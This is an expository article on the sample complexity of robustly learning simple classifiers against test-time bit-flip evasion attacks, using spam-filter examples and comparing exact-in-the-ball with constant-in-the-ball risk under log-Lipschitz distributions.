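# How the training data needed for a robust classifier grows with the adversary's test-time budget

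## What does it mean to ask how much data a robust classifier needs?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". In machine learning, an algorithm builds the classifier from labeled examples. A classifier is robust if its labels stay correct even when an adversary deliberately alters the inputs by a limited amount. Making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy and increase computing time, and it may also require many more examples. Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that proves what learning algorithms can and cannot do. For some simple kinds of classifier, researchers in this field have proved upper and lower limits on the number of examples needed, as a function of how much the adversary may change the input.

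### Two ways to attack a spam filter

An email filter might have a fixed list of n words. It represents each email as a string of n bits, one per word, with 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The filter uses only those bits to classify the email.

A spammer can attack this filter before or after it is trained. In an evasion attack, the filter has already learned from clean mail, and the spammer edits a new message to get it through. Misspelling a suspicious word turns its bit from 1 to 0, and adding a few harmless words turns their bits from 0 to 1. In a poisoning attack, the spammer tampers with the training data so that the filter learns the wrong rule.

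Spam filters were an early target of both evasion and poisoning, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, demonstrated evasion against linear filters, which add up a weight for each word. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated poisoning by generating spam that contained long runs of words found in legitimate mail. A filter that trained on this spam started to block legitimate messages.

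The question of data and budget concerns evasion attacks, in which the adversary changes inputs only at test time. Nobody tampers with the training set, and every label in it is correct, so the learner has the same kind of examples it would have without an adversary. Any need for extra data is due only to the harder test.

### Inputs, distance and budget

The set of all n-bit strings is written {0,1}^n and contains 2^n inputs. The Hamming distance between two of them is the number of positions in which they differ, so 10101 and 10100 are at distance 1. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study inputs of this kind in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* and regard Hamming distance as the only meaningful distance for them. It is still a simplification, because a real spammer can do without some words more easily than others, while the Hamming distance counts each word equally.

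The adversary's budget, ρ, is the largest number of bits it may flip in one test input. With ρ = 0 there is no adversary. Even a small budget gives the adversary many options. If the filter has 1,000 words, a spammer with a budget of 1 can turn a message into any of 1,001 strings (counting the original), with a budget of 2 into about 500,000, and with a budget of 3 into about 167 million.

### Probably approximately correct learning

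To count examples, we need a definition of success. The usual one, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) lays out its parts as follows.

There is a true labelling function, the target c, which gives every input its correct label. The learner does not know c. It does know a class C of functions to which c belongs, for example all rules of a certain simple form. Inputs arrive at random from some probability distribution D, also unknown, and the learner receives m of them, independently of one another and each with its correct label. From these it produces a function of its own, the hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh input from the same distribution:

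error(h) = Pr over x from D of [h(x) ≠ c(x)].

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most ε. The error allowance ε, the "approximately correct" part, is needed because some inputs are so rare that a learner would have to go through nearly all the others before seeing them. The failure allowance δ, the "probably" part, covers the chance that the random sample is very unrepresentative.

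The sample complexity is the number of labelled random examples a learner needs to meet this standard. In Valiant's framework, the guarantee must hold for every target in the class and every distribution D, but the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, but may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest.

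Evasion attacks break this assumption. The spammer starts from an ordinary message, but the edited version need not look like anything D commonly produces. A hypothesis can be wrong on a set of very rare inputs and still pass the PAC test easily, and an adversary would look for those inputs.

### Why "polynomial" marks the line

Theorists usually ask first whether the sample complexity is polynomial, meaning that some fixed polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ bounds the number of examples needed. A bound of n²/ε qualifies, but 2^n does not. Many definitions also let the polynomial depend on the size of the target, which is the length of its shortest description.

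The convention comes from the study of computation, and Valiant adopted it for learning with the phrase "feasible (i.e., polynomial) number of steps". Going from 1,000 words to 2,000 multiplies n² by four, while 2^n goes from a number with 302 digits to one with 603. An algorithm spends at least one step reading each example, so a learner that needs more than polynomially many examples cannot run in polynomial time. A learner that needs only polynomially many may still not run in polynomial time, because finding a good rule in the data can itself take too long. The results on robustness and budget mostly concern only the number of examples, and a lower bound on that number applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power.

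The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth describes what happens as n increases, and it can mislead at any particular n. With 1,000 bits, the polynomial n⁵ is a million billion examples, while the exponential 2^(n/100) is 1,024. Still, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) is a doctoral thesis that gathers much of the theory for bit strings, and Gourdeau takes a "reasonable" amount of data to mean a polynomial amount. The results below follow that usage.

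### A rule simple enough to follow by hand

Much of the theory uses a simple class of rules called monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1, and its length is the number of bits in that set. "Monotone" means that the rule can require a bit to be 1 but never 0. For example, if each bit records whether a message contains a particular word, a monotone conjunction of length 2 might mark a message as spam exactly when it contains both "prize" and "claim".

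The standard way to learn such a rule is by elimination. The learner starts with the hypothesis that requires every variable. For each example with label 1, it drops the variables that are 0 in that example, because the rule does not need them. It ignores examples with label 0.

Suppose the five bits stand for "prize", "meeting", "claim", "invoice" and "urgent", in that order, and that the target is x₁ ∧ x₃, where ∧ means "and". Four labelled messages arrive:

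| Message | Label | Variables dropped | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 10111 | 1 | x₂ | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 01100 | 0 | none | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 11101 | 1 | x₄ | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |
| 00111 | 0 | none | x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ |

The learner has dropped "meeting" and "invoice", but its rule still requires spam to contain "urgent" because both spam messages happened to contain it. One more spam message without that word, such as 10100, would correct the rule.

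The method never drops a variable that belongs to the target, because such a variable is 1 in every positive example. The hypothesis therefore requires every variable the target requires, and possibly others, so it can miss spam but never labels a legitimate message as spam. It also classifies every training example correctly. All of its variables are 1 in every positive example, and each negative example has a 0 in at least one target variable, which the hypothesis still contains.

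### The baseline: about 13,900 examples

How many examples does elimination need? For a finite class C, any learner whose hypothesis comes from C and fits all its training examples succeeds once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)),

where |C| is the number of functions in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. Gourdeau gives this bound under its usual name, Occam's razor, and credits it to Blumer and colleagues in 1987.

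Call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |C| bad functions, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with the target on all m examples is at most |C|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. If no bad function agrees on all m examples, any function the learner picks that does agree on them has error at most ε.

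There are 2^n monotone conjunctions over n variables, one for each set of variables (the empty set gives the rule that always outputs 1). Suppose a filter uses n = 1,000 words, with ε = δ = 0.05. These values allow an error of 5 per cent and a failure rate of one sample in twenty. Then ln|C| is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693.1, and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Multiplying their sum, 696.1, by 1/ε = 20 gives about 13,900 examples.

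Almost all of that figure comes from the size of the class. Lowering the failure rate from one in twenty to one in a million adds only about 200 examples. Doubling the number of words or halving the allowed error roughly doubles the total. The number of possible messages, 2^1,000, hardly matters because it enters only through a logarithm.

The figure is guaranteed to be enough for even the worst distribution, so a learner can need far fewer examples on easier data. For the five-bit filter, the same formula gives about 130 examples, four times the number of distinct messages. The formula's growth rate is right, however. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) gives the ordinary sample complexity of conjunctions as Θ(n), meaning that the upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to n.

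If a class contains infinitely many functions, ln|C| is infinite, so we use the VC dimension d (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) instead. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best upper and lower bounds on ordinary sample complexity both grow in proportion to d. For monotone conjunctions on n bits, d is n.

### Adding the adversary

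All of this is for ρ = 0. The half-trained five-bit filter gives an idea of what changes. Its hypothesis x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ and the target x₁ ∧ x₃ disagree only on messages that contain "prize" and "claim" but not "urgent". There are four of these among the 32 possible messages, so if all messages are equally likely the error is 12.5 per cent. Now let a spammer flip one bit. The message 10101 is spam, and the filter catches it. Without the word "urgent" it becomes 10100, which is still spam and goes through. In total, 16 of the 32 messages are either in the set of four or one flip away from it, and with two flips the count rises to 28. An error that looked tolerable is within reach from half of all messages, and then from nearly all of them. (This counts a disagreement with the target as the error, which is one of two definitions in use.)

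One remedy is to collect more data until the disagreement is so small that the adversary can seldom reach it. In the five-bit case, one well-chosen message would be enough. With 1,000 words and a rule that requires many of them at once, a random sample may almost never contain the informative messages. For monotone conjunctions, Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the budget. Their result does not settle the question for small budgets, other classes of rules, or learners that have more than random examples. The open question in each of these cases is how the baseline of 13,900 changes as ρ rises from 0.

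## When does a changed prediction count as an error?

Suppose a spammer takes the message 10101, which contains "prize", "claim" and "urgent", and deletes "claim". The half-trained five-bit filter correctly labelled the original as spam, but it labels the edited message, 10001, as legitimate. The target labels a message as spam only if it contains both "prize" and "claim", so the new label is correct. It counts as an error only if we compare it with the true label of the original message instead of the edited one. Researchers have defined robustness both ways, and the number of examples a learner needs depends on which definition they use.

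### The two definitions

Let x be a test input drawn from the distribution D, and let z be the version of x that the adversary passes to the classifier. The adversary can choose any z within distance ρ of x, including x itself. These inputs form the ball of radius ρ around x.

The exact-in-the-ball risk of a hypothesis h against a target c is

R^E_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D of [∃z within ρ of x with h(z) ≠ c(z)],

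where ∃ means "there exists". In words, it is the probability that h and c disagree on some input within distance ρ of a random test input. For this risk to be zero, h must match c exactly throughout the ball around every input that D can produce.

The constant-in-the-ball risk is

R^C_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D of [∃z within ρ of x with h(z) ≠ c(x)].

The only change is that c(x) replaces c(z). The risk is now the probability that the hypothesis gives some input within distance ρ of a random test input x a label other than x's true label. To avoid an error at x, the hypothesis must label x correctly and give the same label to every input within distance ρ of x.

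Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call these error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. When ρ = 0, both equal the ordinary error. Three edits to the five-bit messages show how they differ when ρ = 1. The filter's only fault is that it also requires "urgent".

| Edit | True label before | True label after | Filter's answer after | Exact-in-the-ball error? | Constant-in-the-ball error? |
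|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10101 → 10100 (delete "urgent") | spam | spam | legitimate | yes | yes |
| 10101 → 10001 (delete "claim") | spam | legitimate | legitimate | no | yes |
| 00100 → 10100 (add "prize") | legitimate | spam | legitimate | yes | no |

If all 32 messages are equally likely, both risks are 1/2 for this filter, but only eight messages contribute to both. Adding the missing training example, 10100, makes the filter drop "urgent" and become identical to the target. Its exact-in-the-ball risk then falls to 0, while its constant-in-the-ball risk rises to 3/4. A single flip can change the prediction by removing a word from a message that has both of the target's words, or by adding the missing word to a message that has one, so only messages with neither word always keep their prediction.

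Another definition, which Diochnos and colleagues call prediction-change risk, is the probability that the adversary can make h(z) differ from h(x), regardless of the true labels. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a prediction-change risk of zero, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets the definition aside for that reason.

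### The error region and its expansion

The error region E is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree. Its ρ-expansion, E_ρ, contains every input within distance ρ of some member of E. An adversary who starts from x can cause an exact-in-the-ball error if and only if the ball around x contains a member of E. Distance is symmetric, so this happens exactly when x is within ρ of E, and therefore

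R^E_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D of [x ∈ E_ρ].

The identity lets us answer a question about an adversary by finding the size of a set, as we did earlier when we counted the messages within one or two flips of the filter's mistakes.

The exact-in-the-ball definition also makes it possible to use general theorems about how sets grow. Among sets of n-bit strings of a given size, the ones that expand least are roughly Hamming balls. Diochnos and colleagues applied this classical fact to the error region under the uniform distribution, where every string is equally likely. If a hypothesis has an ordinary error of 0.01, an adversary needs at most about 1.17√n bit flips to raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to 1/2, whatever the shape of the error region. For n = 1,000, that is about 37 flips, and about 74 are enough to raise the risk to 0.99.

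Constant-in-the-ball risk depends instead on the expansion of each of the hypothesis's own decision regions. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, write it as the probability that x has true label 0 and lies within ρ of the region where h outputs 1, plus the probability that x has true label 1 and lies within ρ of the region where h outputs 0. Even a perfect hypothesis has a high risk if many inputs lie within ρ of its decision boundary.

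### The target's own risk

Parity functions are the extreme case. A parity function outputs 1 when the number of 1s in a chosen set of positions is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. For every ρ ≥ 1 and every distribution, the target's constant-in-the-ball risk against itself is therefore 1, even though parities are PAC-learnable. Under the uniform distribution, a function that always outputs 0 has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk, 1/2. The target's exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, as always, because its error region is empty.

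Conjunctions have the same problem in a milder form. For a monotone conjunction of length 3 under the uniform distribution, with ρ = 1, the three bits form eight equally likely patterns. From 111, any flip changes the label from 1 to 0. From 011, 101 and 110, flipping the single 0 changes the label from 0 to 1. The other four patterns need at least two flips, so the target's constant-in-the-ball risk is 4/8 = 1/2. A function that always outputs 0 errs only on 111, so its risk is 1/8. Gourdeau proves that this constant function has a lower risk than the target for every length k, 1/2^k compared with (k + 1)/2^k.

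For longer rules, the effect is small at ρ = 1 but grows with the budget. For k = 10, the target's risk is about 1 per cent with one flip and 17 per cent with three.

Constant-in-the-ball risk can be zero only if no two inputs with different true labels can be turned into the same altered input. For bit strings, this means that any two inputs with different labels must differ in more than 2ρ positions. No non-constant target meets this condition under the uniform distribution, because every string occurs and at least two strings that differ in one position have different labels.

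When the inputs are far enough apart, one risk can be 0 while the other is 1. Suppose D produces only 000 and 111, each half the time, the target is the first bit, and the adversary can flip one bit (ρ = 1). The hypothesis outputs the majority value of the three bits. One flip never changes the majority in 000 or 111, so the hypothesis has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0. But the adversary can turn 000 into 100, which the target labels 1 and the hypothesis labels 0, or 111 into 011, which the target labels 0 and the hypothesis labels 1. The exact-in-the-ball risk is therefore 1. If the hypothesis is the target itself, its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, but its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1 because flipping the first bit changes its output.

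### Four points of comparison

Gourdeau compares the definitions on four points:

| | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target always have zero risk? | no | yes |
| Is the target always a best hypothesis? | no | yes |
| Is a labelled sample enough to measure the risk on that sample? | yes | no |
| What is the best hypothesis as ρ approaches n? | a constant function | the target, exactly |

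The third row shows the main practical advantage of the constant definition. Given a training example x and its label c(x), anyone can run h on every input in the ball and check whether its answer ever differs from c(x). The exact definition also requires the true label of each altered input. Almost none of these labels are in the training set, so they would have to come from someone who knows the target. This limits a learner's ability to measure exact-in-the-ball risk, but a proof can still guarantee that an algorithm's risk is low without the algorithm computing it.

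Constant-in-the-ball risk can still be hard to measure, because even a small budget can allow millions of altered messages. For images, researchers usually run several strong attacks and count the test images on which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses this method and notes that it gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

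The fourth row concerns an adversary with an almost unlimited budget. At ρ = n, the adversary can turn any input into any other. If h disagrees with c on even one string, the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1, so the learner must identify c exactly. Under the constant definition, any hypothesis that uses both labels has risk 1, so the best hypothesis gives every input the more common label.

### The case for each definition

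The constant definition suits data whose classes are well separated. Gourdeau's example is CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. No slight change to the pixels turns a boat into a dog, so if the classifier's answer changes, it is wrong. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity", meaning that every input z in the ball around x has the same true label as x, or c(z) = c(x). When it holds, the two risks are equal, so measuring the constant version also gives the exact one.

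Liu (2026) defines all three risks in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* and prefers the constant version because the true class of an altered input is usually unavailable. The constant version also makes sense when there is no target function, for instance when people disagree about an input and give it different labels. It is the more widely used definition, and most sample bounds for robust learning apply to it, including those in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026).

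The exact definition suits data near a true boundary. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a few extra strokes turn some of the 3s into 8s, and a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong even though its prediction is stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested classifiers on images altered with the aim of changing the true label but not the classifier's answer, and showed the images to 40 people. When these people judged that the label had changed, the models that were more robust in the usual sense tended to agree with them less often. This is good evidence that training a classifier to keep its answer constant can go too far, although a smaller budget would exclude some of those images.

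Diochnos and colleagues also found a large difference in an experiment without images. They ran the elimination algorithm on 100-bit strings from the uniform distribution, with 7,232 examples per run, and measured the average number of flips an adversary needs to cause an error. When the target had 20 or more variables, the algorithm almost never saw a positive example, so its hypothesis still required all 100 variables, as it had before training. Under the constant definition, this hypothesis looked very robust because the adversary needed about 50 flips to make it output 1. Under the exact definition, the adversary needed a number of flips equal to about half the target's length, so only about 10 for a target of length 20. Setting the target's variables to 1 made the correct label 1, but the hypothesis still output 0.

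The choice of definition also affects whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that there is a trade-off between the two in a fairly simple setting, using the constant sense of robustness. Under the exact definition, the target minimises both the ordinary error and the robust risk, so the two goals cannot conflict in this way, though a learner may still need far more data to achieve low robust risk than low ordinary error.

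### Adaptive and mixed definitions

Some researchers still require a constant label around each point but let the radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, start from two equally likely points with opposite labels, closer together than the budget. A classifier that labels both points correctly has constant-in-the-ball risk 1, while a constant function has risk 1/2. The most accurate classifier and the one with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk therefore disagree on half of the data. This can happen even when the budget is only slightly too large for the distribution.

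A single small radius doesn't work well either. In another of their examples, two points with opposite labels are 0.2 apart in one part of the plane, and another such pair elsewhere is 1.1 apart. A common radius can be at most 0.1, which requires far less robustness around the second pair than the data would allow.

They propose that a classifier should label x correctly and keep that label constant out to the largest radius around x at which the most accurate possible classifier keeps its own label constant. For a conjunction of length 3, this radius is 0 around 111 and 2 around 000. For a parity function it is 0 everywhere, so the requirement reduces to ordinary accuracy.

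A learner does not know the best classifier, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the training set. They take the distance from each example to the nearest one with a different label and multiply it by a constant. If the constant is at most 1/2, the balls of this radius around examples with different labels never overlap. They prove that when labels are deterministic, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, still approaches zero ordinary error after points from these balls are added to the training data. The published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), states this conclusion in its title. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* likewise attributes the apparent trade-off to a definition of robustness that requires predictions to be too constant.

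Others restrict the adversary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), an alteration counts as adversarial only if it keeps the label given by a reference classifier, which is treated as the truth. Of the three edits in the table above, only the deletion of "urgent" would then count. The target has zero risk under this definition, but if someone adds "prize" to a legitimate message and the filter lets the resulting spam through, that doesn't count as an error.

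*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which the true label depends on a single direction in the input space. The adversary can move only at right angles to that direction, so the true label never changes. This restriction is possible because the model's designer knows which direction determines the label. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) approximate the label-changing directions for real images. They treat the directions from an image towards training images of other classes as unsafe, and score an alteration by how far it moves along them. In their experiments, heavy blur or noise that left the true label intact scored low, while alterations that changed the label did not. They still judge the classifier by the label of the original image, and point out that this measures "stability rather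 than correctness".

Pydi and Jog keep the constant version rather than propose a mixed definition. They make it rigorous for real-valued inputs, where the expansion of a set can be so irregular that its probability is undefined. This problem does not arise for bit strings because there are only finitely many of them.

For bit strings, Gourdeau and colleagues chose the exact definition because they wanted the adversary's power to come from finding inputs where the hypothesis and target differ, and because under the uniform distribution the classes are never far enough apart for the error to reach zero under the constant definition. With the exact definition, a learner that has identified the target makes no errors at any budget. The extra examples are needed to get the labels right on inputs that the training data may seldom contain.

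## Why can one flipped bit defeat any learner when nothing is assumed about the data?

The baseline of 13,900 examples holds for every distribution D, which makes it a distribution-free guarantee. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, almost no class of functions has such a guarantee, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

### Two rules that agree on every example

Suppose a class contains only two functions, c₁, which outputs bit 1 of the input, and c₂, which outputs bit 2. Suppose also that D produces only strings in which these two bits are equal, and that every other bit is a fair coin flip. In the spam filter, "prize" and "claim" would appear either together or not at all. One target marks a message as spam if it contains "prize", the other if it contains "claim".

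Both targets give every training example the same label, so a learner cannot tell which one is correct, however many messages it reads. This does no harm in ordinary learning, because either function has an error of 0. But a spammer with a budget of 1 can delete "prize" from a message that contains both words, which makes it legitimate according to c₁ and spam according to c₂. Adding one of the words to a message with neither also makes the targets disagree. Every input that D produces is therefore one flip away from an input on which the targets disagree, so the exact-in-the-ball risk of one against the other is 1. Gourdeau and colleagues use this example to separate ordinary learning from robust learning.

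The class has VC dimension 1, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the Occam bound guarantees ordinary learning from 74 examples under any distribution, but no number of examples is enough for robust learning. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) uses an even simpler distribution, which produces only the all-zeros string, to show that robust learning also fails for learners that can query inputs near their examples, but not as far away as the adversary can reach.

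### From two targets to a lower bound

A learner doesn't have to choose between c₁ and c₂. It can output any function h, so a proof must also rule out a compromise that does fairly well against both. For this, Gourdeau and colleagues use a triangle inequality for the exact-in-the-ball risk R:

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

The inequality holds for every h, every distribution and every budget. Suppose an input x counts towards the left-hand side. Then some z within distance ρ of x has c₁(z) ≠ c₂(z). Since h(z) cannot equal both, x counts towards at least one of the risks on the right. Adding up the probabilities of all such x gives the inequality.

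Now choose the target by tossing a fair coin. The labelled sample is the same whichever way the coin lands, so the learner's hypothesis cannot depend on the result. Its average risk over the two outcomes is

½R(h, c₁) + ½R(h, c₂) ≥ ½R(c₁, c₂) = ½.

If a learner's expected risk, averaged over the two targets, is at least 1/2, then it is at least 1/2 on at least one of them. So every learner has a fixed target on which it does badly, even though the proof uses a coin flip to choose the target.

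An expected risk of 1/2 is far too high for a PAC-style guarantee. A learner whose risk is at most 0.05 with probability 0.95 has an expected risk below 0.1, even if its risk is 1 whenever it fails. A hypothesis that compromises between the targets, by copying bit 1 when bit 3 is 0 and bit 2 when bit 3 is 1, still has a risk of exactly 1/2 against each target when ρ = 1.

### Only trivial classes escape

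In this example, half of all strings never occur in the data, and the adversary tests the learner on exactly those strings. But learners can fail even when every string has a positive probability, as Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 and restated in the extended journal version of 2021. Their theorem is that a class is efficiently robustly learnable under all distributions if and only if it is trivial. A trivial class has at most two functions for each input length, and if it has two, they differ on every input. The pair "always spam" and "always legitimate" is trivial, so a single labelled example identifies the target. Monotone conjunctions are not trivial, and neither is any richer class that contains them.

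The proof starts by finding two functions in the class that agree on one input and disagree on another. Any non-trivial class has such a pair. For instance, if the class has three functions, two of them must agree on any given input because there are only two labels, and those two must disagree somewhere because they are different functions. Flipping one bit at a time changes the input where the pair agrees into the input where it disagrees, so at some step the pair must go from agreeing to disagreeing. The two functions agree on the input just before that step, called z, but disagree after one more bit is flipped.

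The next step is to build a distribution around z. A bit is relevant if changing it can change the output of either function. Each relevant bit independently matches z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny, and every other bit is a fair coin flip. Every string can occur, but nearly all the probability is on strings that match z in every relevant bit. The two functions agree on all of those strings, but in each one a single flip can make them disagree.

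Suppose the 1,000-word filter has two candidate targets. The first requires "prize" and "claim", and the second also requires "urgent". Each of these three words is independently missing from a message with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one of 13,900 training messages is missing one of the words is at most 13,900 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 4.2 per cent. So with probability at least 95.8 per cent, the labels fit both targets. Without an adversary, the two targets disagree on about one message in a million. Their robust risk against each other is above 0.99999, because deleting "urgent" from almost any message makes them disagree. By the coin-toss argument, any learner has an expected robust risk of at least about 0.48 on one of the two targets.

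The elimination algorithm would almost certainly output the longer rule, as it did in the five-bit example, so it would fail against the spammer if the shorter rule is the target. A learner that prefers shorter rules would fail if the longer rule is the target.

More data would help here only once the number of examples approaches 1/η, which is a million. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore let η shrink faster than one over any polynomial in n, for example as 2^(−√n). A sample of any polynomial size fails to separate the two targets once n is large enough. With η = 0, no amount of data is enough, just as when two bits are always equal. Gourdeau notes that this construction works for every non-trivial class.

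The theorem depends on the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the learner already has every label it needs, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* proves that distribution-free robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

Gourdeau describes the distribution in the proof as "badly-behaved, and quite unnatural", so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular data set. But it means a positive result must either assume something about the distribution or give the learner more than random examples.

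### Limiting how sharply probability can change

In the three-word example, deleting "urgent" from a typical message changes its probability by a factor of about a million. An obvious repair is to limit that factor. A distribution D is α-log-Lipschitz if, for any two strings x and x′ that differ in exactly one bit,

|log D(x) − log D(x′)| ≤ log α.

Equivalently, neither string is more than α times as likely as the other. The constant α is at least 1 and does not grow with n. (A Lipschitz function is one that changes at a bounded rate, and here that function is the logarithm of the probability.)

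Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012) used the same condition in *Learning using Local Membership Queries* and called it "locally α-smooth". They studied learners that can ask for the labels of inputs close to their training examples. They reasoned that an input's frequency reflects how natural it is, so close neighbours should not have vastly different frequencies.

The condition is equivalent to a limit on how well any one bit of an input can be predicted from the others. When all the other bits are known, two strings remain possible, and neither is more than α times as likely as the other, so the missing bit takes each value with probability at least 1/(1 + α). With α = 9, someone who knows everything about a message except whether it contains "urgent" can guess whether it does with at most 90 per cent accuracy.

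Only the uniform distribution has α = 1. If the bits are independent, the condition holds when each bit is 1 with a probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α). For α = 9, every word must appear in 10 to 90 per cent of messages.

The bits may also depend on one another. Suppose bit 1 is a fair coin flip, bit 2 copies it with probability q and takes the opposite value otherwise, and the remaining bits are fair coin flips. For q above 1/2, the smallest α that works is q/(1 − q), which is 9 for q = 0.9 and 99 for q = 0.99. At q = 1 the two bits are always equal, as "prize" and "claim" were earlier, and no α is large enough. If two kinds of mail each satisfy the condition with the same α, an inbox that mixes them also satisfies it with that α.

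The proofs mostly use one consequence of the definition. For any s bits and any choice of values for them, a random input has all s values with probability at least (1/(1 + α))^s and at most (α/(1 + α))^s. For s = 1, this follows from the statement about prediction. For larger s, we can fix the bits one at a time, because the distribution of the remaining bits is still α-log-Lipschitz after some have been fixed.

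| α | 3 chosen bits: lowest and highest probability | 10 chosen bits: lowest and highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 (exactly) | 0.00098 (exactly) |
| 2 | 0.037 and 0.30 | 0.000017 and 0.017 |
| 9 | 0.001 and 0.73 | 0.0000000001 and 0.35 |

The shorter and longer spam rules disagree on messages that contain "prize" and "claim" but not "urgent", so one such message with its label is enough to show which rule is correct. This condition fixes three bits, so with α = 9 the lower bound implies that at least one message in 1,000 meets it. The chance that 13,900 examples include none is then less than one in a million.

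The targets "output bit 1" and "output bit 2" are even easier to tell apart. Whatever the other bits are, bit 1 differs from bit 2 with probability at least 1/10, so 29 examples are enough to distinguish the targets with 95 per cent probability. Once the learner has done so, the adversary's budget no longer matters.

The upper bound limits how often a random input matches a long list of required values, which helps prove that an adversary with a small budget can seldom produce such an input. The condition also limits how unusual an altered input can be, because each flip changes the probability by at most a factor of α, and ρ flips by at most α^ρ. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this factor is only polynomial in n when the number of flips is proportional to log n. For α = 2 and n = 1,000, the factor for ten flips is at most 1,024.

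### Is the assumption reasonable?

The main argument for assuming a log-Lipschitz distribution is that this is less restrictive than assuming independence. Gourdeau gives the example of height and weight, which are correlated in any realistic data set. The condition allows such a correlation as long as neither feature nearly determines the other.

The assumption doesn't allow duplicated features, meaning two bits that are always equal. Gourdeau defends this by arguing that an input in which the two copies differ "does not represent a meaningful instance" of the problem, so it may be unfair to test a learner on it. This is convincing when the same measurement appears twice. If a medical record has two bits for "over 80 kilograms" and they differ, there may be no correct diagnosis to compare with the classifier's answer. The argument is less convincing for two words that happen to occur together.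 A message with "prize" but not "claim" is meaningful and has a true label, and a spammer can easily write one, so the assumption excludes a real attack.

Rare features are a problem even if they are independent. A word that appears in one message in 1,000 requires α to be at least 999, and many words in a filter's vocabulary are rarer than that. The guaranteed probability of a three-bit pattern then falls to one in a billion. For one class of simple if-then rules, Gourdeau and colleagues guarantee that their method can handle a budget inversely proportional to (1 + α) log(1 + α). At α = 999, that budget is about 5,000 times smaller than under the uniform distribution, which in practice leaves less than one flip. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still succeed on such data without the guarantee.

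Log-Lipschitz distributions also give every bit string a positive probability. If one string had probability 0, its neighbours would too, and so on through the whole space. The probability can fall by a factor of α with every flip, so a string 700 flips from the nearest real image may be α^700 times less likely than that image. Most bit strings are noise when the data are images or text, but because noise can be this rare, its positive probability is on its own a weak objection to the log-Lipschitz assumption.

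Predictability is a more serious difficulty. When one letter is missing from a sentence, or one pixel from a photograph, the rest usually leaves little doubt about what belongs there, so any α that fits such data must be enormous. The exact definition also requires every string to have a true label, and some strings may not have one. Awasthi and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which a learning algorithm constructed images of handwritten characters for people to label. The images often looked meaningless to the labelers.

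Gourdeau suggests probabilistic Lipschitzness, a condition that Urner and Ben-David proposed in 2013, as a possible alternative or addition. It is a joint condition on the distribution and the target that requires a gap between the two classes but allows some inputs to lie close to the boundary. In 2023 Gourdeau left open whether this would lead to better sample bounds.

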